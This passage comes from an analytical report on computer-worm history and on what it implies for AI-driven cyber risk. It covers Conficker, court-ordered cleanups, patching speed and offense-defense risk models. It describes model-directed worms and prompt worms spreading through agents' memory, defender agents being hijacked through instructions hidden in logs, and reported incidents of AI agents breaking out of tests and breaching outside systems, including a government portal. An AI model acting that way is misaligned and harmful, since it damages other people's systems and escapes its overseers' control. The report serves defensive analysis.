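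There is no good measurement of how many machines the counter-worm released against Blaster protected. It probably protected few from Blaster itself, which had already been spreading for a week. A counter-worm can reduce the first worm's victims only if it starts early or spreads faster, and a faster one adds more traffic. The patches it installed may have been more useful against later worms that used the same flaw.

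### Conficker

Conficker's creators could change the worm after releasing it, so defenders had to keep up with them for months. It appeared on November 21, 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

Machines infected with Conficker computed a new list of 250 web addresses each day and checked them for instructions, because a single fixed address would have been easy to seize. The worm's creators could run the same calculation, register any address on the list and reach their whole botnet. Researchers soon worked out how the list was made, so they could register the addresses first.

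Defenders had already tried registering a botnet's addresses against Srizbi. The security company FireEye bought up Srizbi's addresses for about two weeks in 2008, then ran out of money, and the botnet's owners regained control. Against Conficker, ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, and most of the companies that register them waived their fees. Microsoft, several antivirus companies, universities and the operators of .com, .org and other domains formed the Conficker Working Group. By the time the group announced itself on February 12, 2009, it had registered every address for the next ten days. Calls from infected machines went to sinkholes, and the group collected the sinkhole data at Georgia Tech.

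Conficker's authors responded within days. On February 16 a new version appeared that could receive updates without using the addresses. A larger revision, Conficker C, followed later that month. Starting on April 1, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the operators of all those domains to cooperate, and nearly all did.

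The longer list made each address that defenders missed less useful to the worm's creators. Machines with the early versions tried every address on their list, so one missed address could give the creators control of any machine that contacted it that day. On March 10 and March 17, the group overlooked two addresses, and more machines upgraded to version C. A machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so one missed address would reach about 1 percent of those machines, and the creators would have needed about 70 to reach half. However, infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching a few would have been enough to start spreading an update.

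The group's members consider it a success that the worm's authors never gained full control of the botnet. The authors still updated nearly a million machines, and on April 7 they used version C to install a program that scared people into buying fake antivirus software, but they seem to have attempted nothing worse. The evidence for the group's effect comes mostly from its own members, some of whom suspected that the authors had never tried very hard.

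The group considered cleanup its biggest failure. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the early versions. In January 2009, about 30 percent of Windows computers lacked the patch, many of them running pirated copies. Conficker also blocked infected computers from antivirus websites and copied itself to USB sticks, which reinfected machines that people had just cleaned. Version C, which worried the group most, shrank from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The other versions lasted so long that Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the effort, describes an infection as a sign of very old systems that probably have other problems too.

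### Cleaning other people's machines with a court's permission

The Conficker group could have tried to order the infected machines to remove the worm, but it had no legal right to change other people's computers. US authorities have since obtained court permission to do so, case by case. In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood and send infected machines a command to stop running the program. In 2021 the FBI went further and removed hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers before their owners knew. It didn't patch the servers, so the owners still had to fix the vulnerability. In 2023 it redirected about 700,000 computers in the Qakbot botnet to its own server, which sent them a program that uninstalled the malware.

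A cleanup that ended in January 2025 targeted a worm, a version of the PlugX spying software used by hackers linked to China. It copied itself through USB sticks and kept spreading after its operators abandoned it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address used to control it for $7, and within months received connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses. Its researchers found that the worm had a built-in command to delete itself. French police arranged to send that command to infected machines in several countries, and the FBI, with warrants from a court in Pennsylvania, used it on about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

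All these operations except the one on email servers depended on malware that took commands from a remote server. The PlugX cleanup came years after the infections and could not remove the malware from USB sticks that were not plugged in.

### Which methods would work on an adaptive worm

An adaptive AI worm weakens defenses that rely on knowing the attack in advance. According to a footnote in *Internet Quarantine*, a worm could keep changing its form, and in the extreme case every infected host would need its own signature and a content filter would work no better than a blacklist. The Toronto worm's attacks vary in this way, but the program that directs the model stays mostly the same from one machine to the next. Defenders could write a signature for that program, which would work until the worm rewrote it.

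A single patch also achieves less. Patching the flaw that EternalBlue used would have stopped WannaCry, but the same patch would have closed only one of dozens of routes in the Toronto network, some of which no patch could close. Limits on new connections would hardly matter, because the worm spends its time working out how to attack a few machines. It has no controller whose address defenders could seize, and no delete command like PlugX's that a court could authorize them to use. A flaw in the program that directs the model could serve as a kill switch. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm something similar, a check meant to keep it from running outside the laboratory.

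Isolating infected machines still works, and the worm's slowness makes it much easier. As with blacklisting, each machine must go offline before it infects one other on average. That limit was about 14 seconds for Slammer, but it is between 1.7 and 2.3 days for a worm that doubles every 1.2 to 1.6 days. A company that takes ten days to notice an intrusion would be about five times too slow. On a network with fewer vulnerable machines than Toronto's, though, the worm might spread so slowly that ten days would be soon enough.

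It looks feasible to detect this worm faster, because Guan and colleagues report that it made regular calls to unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines, and tried the same stolen passwords on one computer after another. They warn that a malicious author could have the model hide these traces.

The worm's need for computing power gives defenders another target. Suppose that defenders find and clean the infected GPU machines at a rate of μ per day. The equation for the number of machines able to run the model becomes

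dG/dt = (r·g − μ)·G

so the worm's capacity to think shrinks if μ is larger than r·g. With three takeovers a day for each GPU machine and GPUs in 5 of 33 machines, as in Toronto, defenders would have to clean each one within 2.2 days on average. If one machine in a hundred had a GPU, they would have 33 days, and today's slow detection would be good enough. They could also leave infected cameras and printers until later, because those devices can't attack anything without a model to query.

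A worm could get around this in two ways. The Toronto worm started with GPU machines that it was assumed to have captured elsewhere, so a company with no GPUs of its own would also have to block unexplained connections to the outside. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could steal the keys people use to pay for commercial AI models or cloud computing. The provider could then cut it off by canceling the keys.

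Inside the network, defenders would also have to replace every password and key that an infected machine had held, because the worm's copies share the passwords they find. They should isolate the machine first, since one version of Shai-Hulud could destroy files if a stolen key was canceled. They would have to fix the original weakness before reconnecting a cleaned machine, or the surviving copies could infect it again.

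Dividing a network into segments, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, limits a worm whatever attack it devises. The Toronto network was not segmented, and nobody has published a test of the same worm on one that was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example in which malicious text passes between two kinds of AI agent. Neither kind could keep the text spreading alone, but together they give it a reproduction number of 1.092, just enough for growth. Isolating the agents and keeping the text out of their stored memory cuts the number to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the numbers to illustrate the method, so they are weak evidence of how well isolation would work in practice.

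Cleaning up after a prompt worm may be harder than stopping it. Matsuoka notes that deleting the message that carried the worm doesn't remove a copy already in an agent's memory, and replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on. Restoring a backup can bring the worm's text back, much as infected USB sticks put Conficker back on cleaned computers.

### AI on the defending side

The best evidence on AI-run defense concerns writing patches. In August 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them, in about 45 minutes on average. *Internet Quarantine* had assumed that a patch would take days or longer to design and test. A patch produced in 45 minutes could be ready before a worm like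 Code Red had infected 1 percent of its targets. The patch would still have to reach the machines, a step that took 16 days in 2001.

Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses in a company's network. Welchia did something similar, but without the owners' permission. A model that can work out how to enter a badly configured server can probably also correct the setting, which a software maker's patch would not do. The worm could still break something the company relies on, and Guan and colleagues didn't test the idea.

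Much less is known about letting AI decide on its own which machines to isolate and which passwords to cancel. The experiments with AI-driven worms had no active defenders. An AI defender could act within minutes at any hour, which matters against a fast worm. An alert administrator would be fast enough against a worm that doubles every day and a half, so AI would help more there by detecting the worm. A defending agent also has to read logs and files that the attacker may have written, and these could contain hidden instructions. Attackers would have a strong reason to hijack an agent that can disconnect machines.

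Defenders could also get the strongest models before attackers do. Halstead and Righetti asked their experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent in both groups expected this to lower the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, and some thought the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

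## What institutions changed after the outbreaks

Defenders fought each outbreak with the software settings, laws and contacts that existed at the time. After most of the large outbreaks, somebody changed those conditions. The fastest change came within six weeks, and the slowest took more than seven years.

| Outbreak | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | US Defense Department announced the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) | 6 weeks |
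| ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | The Philippines made hacking a crime | 6 weeks |
| Code Red, July 2001 | Bill Gates told Microsoft to put security first | 6 months |
| Blaster, August 2003 | Microsoft announced monthly patches | 7 weeks |
| Blaster, August 2003 | Microsoft finished Windows XP Service Pack 2 | 12 months |
| Mirai, August 2016 | The UK banned shared default passwords on new devices | Over 7 years |
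| WannaCry, May 2017 | The UK's National Audit Office reported on the NHS | Over 5 months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | The White House published its rules on keeping or disclosing flaws | 6 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | US sanctions on Russian agencies, then charges against six officers | 9 months, then over 3 years |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Lloyd's of London made insurers exclude some state attacks | Almost 6 years |

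The table shows only what came after what. In some cases the people responsible gave another reason for the change.

### CERT and the criminal law

DARPA (1988) announced CERT on December 13. CERT gave researchers on the internet a permanent place to report trouble and get help, which the programmers fighting the Morris worm had lacked. DARPA intended it as a prototype for teams serving other groups of users.

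CERT couldn't make people act on its warnings. It published an advisory about the flaw behind Code Red a month before the worm appeared, and one about Slammer's flaw six months before, but both worms still spread widely.

Prosecutors charged Morris under an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to *The Morris Worm*, he was the first person convicted under it. The Philippines had no such law in 2000, so prosecutors there dropped their case against Onel de Guzman, who wrote ILOVEYOU. The country passed one six weeks after the outbreak, too late to apply to him.

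### Microsoft changes the defaults

Unlike the emergency teams, Microsoft could change the settings on hundreds of millions of computers. In January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all employees a memo that made "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces the memo to Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers stopped development that February for security training.

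Many people were skeptical. eWeek's *Gates* recalls two security programs Microsoft announced in 2001, and says the company had always gone back to putting usability first. The Register, which reprinted the memo, complained that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to stop its email program from launching malicious attachments automatically. The next two years partly justified the skeptics. Slammer spread through a Microsoft product a year after the memo, and Windows Server 2003, released after the training, still contained the flaw that Blaster used.

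Microsoft announced monthly patches seven weeks after Blaster. Halstead and Righetti describe this as an explicit response to worms, but Microsoft's *10 years of update tuesdays* (2013) says only that customers asked most about patch timing. Both may be true, since administrators who had just spent August cleaning up after Blaster had good reason to want a schedule. The schedule also helps attackers. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* (Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, 2020), a study of a mailing list for system administrators, notes that the day after the monthly release is nicknamed "Exploit Wednesday" because attackers start working on the new patches then.

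Windows XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft finished in August 2004, turned on automatic updates and the firewall by default. Windows had been able to install patches by itself since 2000, but only if the owner turned the feature on. The Independent reported that XP first shipped with both update downloads and the firewall off, and that at least half of the copies in use had never received a patch. *Computer Security* (Dyer, 2005), a post to a hobbyists' mailing list, called the firewall inadequate because it blocked only incoming connections, so spyware already on a machine could still send data out. But the firewall did block the kind of connection that Blaster and Sasser had used to get in.

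The new settings didn't reach everyone. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004) reports that about half of Windows personal computers ran versions too old to use the service pack. Many companies also blocked it because its firewall interfered with some of their programs. By December 2005 people had downloaded it about 220 million times, fewer than Microsoft had expected, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft* (2005).

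### From 5 percent to 90 percent

Halstead and Righetti, and Jenkins and colleagues, both report that the new default raised the share of up-to-date XP users from 5 to 90 percent. Both percentages come from *Planet Scale Software Updates* (2006), a study by Microsoft researchers Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, but they describe different groups of people.

The lower number comes from about 70,000 internet addresses that fetched Service Pack 2 from one server, mostly by hand, in August 2004 and January 2005. Fewer than 5 percent had the latest patches, and 60 percent were still running the original release of XP. The higher number comes from 300 million computers that contacted the update service in January 2006, which would not have included computers with updating switched off. If a quarter of all computers had it off and none of those were up to date, the true share would have been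 about 68 percent.

The rise was probably large, but smaller than the two figures suggest. The same study has better evidence on patching speed. Microsoft released a security patch while the researchers were recording, and by the end of that day fewer than 20 percent of the computers that checked in still needed it. In 2001, most hosts took 16 days to patch the flaw behind Code Red.

The gains also varied by country. Among users who downloaded one patch in 2005, about 90 percent of those in the United States and Japan had been up to date with the previous version, compared with 50 to 70 percent in China and France.

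### Why large worms became rare

Johansmeyer lists 13 worms from 1999 to 2004 and only four from the next 19 years. Halstead and Righetti can treat this decline as real only if people exaggerated damage about equally throughout, and the growing gap between mi2g's estimates and surveyed losses suggests that they didn't. A worm in 2010 that did as much damage as an earlier one might not have drawn an estimate large enough to make the list.

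Infection counts are a better guide. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, nine of the 13 early worms infected more than 300,000 machines. Three later worms on the list did too (Storm Worm, Conficker and NotPetya), as did Mirai, which isn't on the list. The rate fell sevenfold, from one and a half such worms a year before 2005 to about one every five years since. Blaster is also missing from the list, and adding it would make the drop larger.

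The timing fits Microsoft's reforms. Sasser, which appeared three months before Service Pack 2, was the last worm on the list to break into Windows machines without a click until Conficker in 2008. Zotob, a smaller worm from August 2005, spread mainly among Windows 2000 machines, which couldn't use the service pack. The firewall didn't stop email worms, which probably declined because of spam filters and tighter controls on attachments. Halstead and Righetti also cite a study that found the average effort needed to write a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

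Criminals' aims changed in the same years. Only one of the 13 early worms, Mimail, clearly had a financial aim, compared with three of the four later ones. Someone who rents out a botnet wants it to go unnoticed, and Conficker had been too conspicuous to use. This could explain why gangs stopped releasing big worms, but not why hobbyists did, since many of them wanted attention.

Fear of prison doesn't explain it well either. German police arrested the teenager who wrote Sasser within about a week of its release, and none of the later worms on the list came from a lone hacker. But a US court had already sent Melissa's author to prison in 2002, and seven more worms on the list appeared in the next two years.

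Mirai suggests that such people were still willing to write worms but that Windows had become too hard for them to attack. Like Windows XP machines in 2003, cameras and routers in 2016 were always connected, rarely patched and insecure by default. Three Americans of about college age wrote Mirai, and they needed little more than a list of factory passwords to get in. The UK's ban on shared default passwords took effect in April 2024 and applies only to devices sold since then.

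### Audits, rules and charges after 2017

Automatic updating helped home users more than organizations, because organizations usually decide for themselves when to install patches and have reasons to wait. Jenkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 50 administrators estimated that 8.6 percent of patches fail on average, and 70 percent said they would avoid or delay updating if problems arose. Code Red had three successive patches. The first was faulty, most people installed the second, and few installed the third, which was the only good one.

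WannaCry showed the weakness of relying on advice to get computers patched. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the health service's computing agency had sent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install the patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. The agency had inspected 88 of England's 236 hospital trusts before the attack, and none had passed. In April 2018 a parliamentary committee reported that all 200 trusts inspected by then had failed, though the standard was demanding. By contrast, Microsoft knew of no infections on Windows 10, which installs its patches by default.

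The outbreak also led to criticism of the NSA for keeping EternalBlue secret. In November 2017 the White House published the rules US agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Several agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the risk to the public, and are supposed to favor disclosure unless they have an overriding reason for secrecy. The process had existed since 2010, so the main change was that outsiders could read the rules. The government doesn't publish its reasoning in individual cases, and outsiders can't tell whether the rules would have led to an earlier warning about EternalBlue.

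US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in 2020. Neither North Korea nor Russia extradites its citizens to the United States, so the charges mostly served to assign blame publicly.

### Who pays for a state's worm

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for NotPetya. Many refused to pay, citing a policy exclusion for damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It reasoned that the exclusion had always applied to traditional warfare, and that the insurers had not changed the wording even as cyberattacks became common. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

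In August 2022, before Merck's case ended, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its members that their cyber policies must exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, starting in March 2023. NotPetya arguably did that to Ukraine, but most of Merck's losses were elsewhere, so a similar claim today would depend on how the policy treats computers outside the country under attack.

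These exclusions determine who bears a loss but do little to prevent it. They also require someone to establish that a state was responsible, which took the US and UK governments almost eight months with NotPetya. They wouldn't apply if an AI agent broke out of a company's test environment and damaged other people's computers, because no state would have sent it.

### The AI measures of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Since 2008 Microsoft has similarly given security companies the details of its patches shortly before releasing them. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member from the program for breaking the confidentiality agreement, after attack code based on the shared information appeared online.

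Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws and Anthropic was offering models with fewer safeguards to more vetted security teams.

Repairs have lagged far behind reports. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

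Anthropic's own figures from three weeks later are better but still low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, of which 629, or 12 percent, had confirmed patches. The two counts probably cover different sets of findings, and both would leave out unrecorded repairs. Software makers also have to get each fix onto their users' machines. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws, starting in January 2027. The deadline may hurry maintainers, but it could also expose unfixed flaws to attackers.

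The incident disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker precedent. Anyone with an infected machine could study the Morris worm, but when an AI agent breaks into something during a test, the company that ran the test may be the only one with a record. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to check for incidents and report them. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June.

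US government testing of AI models before release has no counterpart in the history of worms, since no government tested Windows before Microsoft sold it. An executive order asks companies to give the government previews of powerful models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the administration finished the framework weeks after AI agents had breached companies. The breaches may have sped up the framework, but they didn't prompt it, since the order dates from June and OpenAI disclosed its breakout in late July.

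The secrecy does have a precedent, because the rules on disclosing vulnerabilities also stayed secret for years. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published the testing framework by September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies have read the rules while open-source developers mostly have not. Outsiders who cannot read the rules cannot judge what it means for a model to have been through the tests, or whether the tests are really voluntary, a question Hess (2026) raised in July in *White House reportedly approaches final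 framework for reviewing frontier models*.

The Commerce Department had already gone further on June 12, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The US applied similar controls to encryption software in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges, by which time people all over the world had copies. The action against Anthropic could work because the models run on servers where the company controls access.

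Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model that way, just as nobody could recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it. The model's developer could let the government test it or give defenders early access before releasing the files, but a developer in another country may have no reason to agree. After release, the developer can't see what people do with the model, so it would have no incidents to disclose. Like the settings in Service Pack 2, the safeguards on a hosted model protect people who do nothing, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Early access for defenders is the only one of these measures that would still help after release, because a repaired flaw is closed to every attacker, whatever model the attacker uses, though only on machines that have installed the repair.

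## What worm history implies for forecasts of attack and defense

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that no single offense-defense balance holds across cyberspace. The balance is how hard it is to attack a target compared with defending it, and it depends on who is attacking whom and on each side's skills and technology. Slayton defines it by comparing, for each side, the value of its goal with the cost of pursuing it. On this view, the common question of whether AI will favor attackers or defenders has no one answer for all of cyberspace.

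Slayton's main example is Stuxnet. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the operation probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little, because breaking machinery through a computer is often more expensive than preventing it. The brief attributes most of the apparent advantage of attackers to their simple goals and to poor management by defenders. Many worm authors have had very simple goals, because they needed to get into some machines and didn't care which.

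Halstead and Righetti use a narrower definition from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). The balance is the amount the defender spends divided by the least an attacker must spend for a given chance of success. If a company spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs $10,000 for a 50% chance of getting in, the ratio is 100. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $2,000, the ratio rises to 500, which means AI has favored offense in that contest.

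A higher ratio doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. Halstead and Righetti imagine an AI that helps a few top states find exploits and also helps software makers find and fix flaws. Such an AI could favor offense by this definition and still lower the risk of worms, if those states don't want to release one.

Worms complicate the comparison between attack and defense because a worm's author doesn't have to beat a particular defender, only to find enough neglected machines to keep the worm spreading. Slammer spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier, and better security at well-run companies would not have protected those machines.

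### If both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more, which is roughly what happens when everyone gets a better AI model. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both, growing investment helps offense when investment is low and defense when it is high.

A toy example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds.

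| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, already fixed | Left to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |

The attacker has the largest number of usable flaws when each side finds half of all flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p, the attacker is left with 100·p·(1 − p) that the defender has not fixed. When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds, but when both find nearly all of them, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds.

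The example assumes that a fix reaches every machine. If only a share d of machines installs the fixes, the average machine has 100·p·(1 − d·p) flaws that the attacker can use, and the peak moves to p = 1/(2d). With d at 90 percent, the number of usable flaws falls from about 28 at the peak to 10 when both sides have found every flaw. With d at 50 percent or less, the number rises with every improvement in searching, so the phase that favors defenders never arrives.

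Real repair rates may be below that threshold. Only 12 percent of Project Glasswing's open-source findings had confirmed patches in late November, and users still had to install them. But the example doesn't account for the better models that the project's defenders have, for now, compared with most attackers.

The result also depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they always did, a defender who fixed every flaw immediately would leave nothing to exploit. Halstead and Righetti think that automation might increase the overlap, but that using different models, prompts and tools might reduce it.

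Old software is probably still in the phase that favors attackers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people and programs had missed in 27 years of review, which suggests that earlier searches left many flaws unfound. New software may be in a better position because developers can search it for flaws before release, when no users have to patch it.

### The race between patches and exploits

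Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled phishing, the search for software flaws, and the period after a flaw becomes known. They found that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Better tools for finding flaws could also help attackers more than defenders. They thought people may be overestimating AI's effect on phishing, though more attacks could go undetected.

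How quickly patches are installed strongly affects how long machines stay open to attack. If the number of unpatched machines halves every h days after a patch comes out, and attackers have a working exploit E days after the release, the average machine is open to attack for (h / ln 2)·2^(−E/h) days.

| Time for half the machines to install the patch | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after one day |
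|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 117 days exposed | 143 days |
| 50 days | 48 days | 71 days |
| About 2 days | Almost none | About 2 days |

When companies patch slowly, an AI that writes exploits in a day instead of a month increases exposure by only about a fifth, and halving the time it takes to install patches more than offsets that increase. When companies patch very quickly, exposure is small, but nearly all of it comes from the speed of the exploit. Companies that patch within days used to be almost safe from worms released after a patch, and AI has changed the situation most for these companies.

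How fast people really install patches is surprisingly hard to find out. Halstead and Righetti collected these figures:

| Data from | What people were patching | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2014 | Various common programs | Half the users after 15 to 268 days, 90% after 129 to 799 |
| 2020 | Windows 10 | 90% after a week |
| 2021 | Windows | 80 to 90% after a month |
| 2021 | Microsoft's Exchange email servers | 80% after 10 days, more than 92% after 23 |
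| 2017 and 2025 | Serious flaws found by hired testers | Median of 112 days in 2017, 37 in 2025 |

Lohn and Jackson relied on the oldest of these figures and assumed that half of users typically patch within about 100 days. The Windows figures come from Microsoft and don't quite agree with one another. The Exchange figures probably show faster patching than usual, because administrators knew that hackers were attacking those servers. The last row measures how long companies took to fix their own systems, which isn't quite the same as how long users took to patch.

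Halstead and Righetti guess that 90 percent of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. That seems reasonable for ordinary computers, but 10 percent of the 400 million that were open to EternalBlue would still be 40 million, over 170 times as many as WannaCry infected. The calculation above also assumes that slow owners eventually catch up at the same rate as everyone else. Owners of industrial equipment and cheap cameras often don't, so the calculation understates how exposed those devices are.

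### When the advantage might change hands

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, asks how AI may shift the current balance without first settling whether attackers or defenders are ahead. This makes sense because AI can weaken an argument for one side's advantage in one setting and strengthen it in another. For example, an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. An AI that checks every machine in a company reduces this disadvantage for the company's defenders, while an adaptive worm increases it for anyone without such a system.

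*Deception and Detection*, a more optimistic paper in the journal *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from AI automation because offense requires creative deception. That reasoning fits patient spying better than it fits worms. ILOVEYOU needed only one good trick, and Slammer didn't have to deceive anyone. The argument also looks weaker now that Mythos Preview has written exploits that used to take specialists weeks, though it may still hold for staying hidden in a well-monitored network.

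Halstead and Righetti expect risk to rise for somewhere between two weeks and three months after the release of a capable new model that anyone can download. Both sides would find flaws faster, attackers would write exploits faster and software makers would write patches faster, but people would install patches at about the same speed as before. Several respondents to their survey had the same worry, and one phrase for it was a "dangerous window of vulnerability".

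Defenders start to benefit after perhaps six to 12 months, when software that its makers have tested with AI begins to replace older versions. Apple, Google and Microsoft each release a major operating system update about once a year. What happens after that is less clear, and depends on how many flaws remain in released software, how much new software people write, and how many flaws the makers catch before release.

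The 2017 worms suggest that the benefit begins at six to 12 months and is complete only later. Most of WannaCry's victims used Windows 7, though Microsoft had been selling the much safer Windows 10 for almost two years.

The forecast also treats a model release as a single event. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had a stronger model by June. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, a new period of risk begins before the previous one has ended, and risk could stay high for as long as models keep improving quickly. But Anthropic gave its strongest models to defenders first, so the period of risk from most attackers hasn't begun. It will begin when a comparable open-weight model appears or somebody steals one.

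### Working through the risk model

Halstead and Righetti turn this into a yearly risk by multiplying three factors for each class of attacker: whether that class can launch a destructive worm, whether any member would want to, and how much damage the worm would do. They split capability into making an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work needed to launch the worm.

For the most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia, Halstead and Righetti's median estimates are 95 percent for making the exploit, 100 percent for the rest, and 3 percent for willingness in a given year. Multiplied together, they give 2.85 percent. The chance that at least one class attacks is then

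P = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − p₅)

where each p is one class's yearly chance. This avoids counting a year twice if two classes attack in it.

The same multiplication works for the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters in the survey.

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists working alone | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |
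| Professionals working alone | 0.007% | 0 | 0.03% |
| Teams of about 10 experienced hackers | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State teams of about 100 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| State teams of about 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one of them | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

Halstead and Righetti estimate a baseline of about 4 percent a year before any help from better AI. States account for almost all of it, and the most capable states for about two-thirds. Lone hackers are the most willing but contribute practically nothing, because almost none of them can make an elite exploit.

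The other two columns are very different. In the experts' column, most of the risk comes from the top states, while in the superforecasters' column it is split mainly between second-rank states and hacker teams. The three columns differ mostly in their estimates of willingness, the factor with the least evidence. Multiplying medians is also crude, because each factor's median may come from a different person.

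No worm like WannaCry or NotPetya appeared from 2018 through 2025, which gives a rough check on the estimates. If the yearly chance had been 38 percent, the chance of eight years without one would have been only 2 percent. At 26 percent it would have been 9 percent, and at 4 percent it would have been 71 percent. Willingness may have risen since, but the record still fits the low column better than the two high ones.

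Halstead and Righetti also calculate a base rate of about 13 percent a year from two attacks since 2009. But both worms used the same leaked exploit within two and a half months of the leak. Counting the leak as the event instead gives one event in 17 years, or about 6 percent a year. So little data is statistically compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from 0.2 to 29 percent.

Halstead and Righetti use a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm. At a 4.2 percent yearly chance, the expected annual loss is $420 million for a $10 billion worm and $6.3 billion for a $150 billion worm, so the top of the damage range matters as much as any other figure in the table.

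### What the model gives if AI writes the exploits

Halstead and Righetti then suppose that AI reaches their threshold, where a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers can make an elite exploit. This raises the exploit factor for professionals working alone from 0.1 to 25 percent. The result is only 1.7 percent a year, because the other factors stay at 8 percent for the rest of the work and 85 percent for willingness. If AI also did the rest of the work, the result would be 21 percent a year.

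The rest of the worm, apart from the exploit, then becomes the obstacle, so the forecast depends on whether AI removes that obstacle too. It probably would, at least in part.

An AI this good would presumably help better-resourced attackers at least as much. If every team and state could make elite exploits and nothing else changed, the yearly chance would rise from 4 to 10 percent with Halstead and Righetti's numbers, from 26 to 57 percent with the superforecasters', and from 38 to 56 percent with the experts'. In Halstead and Righetti's published simulations, which use ranges instead of single numbers, the added damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

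All of this leaves out any additional risk from adaptive worms, like the one Guan and colleagues built, and from worms that don't use elite exploits.

### The survey's direct answers

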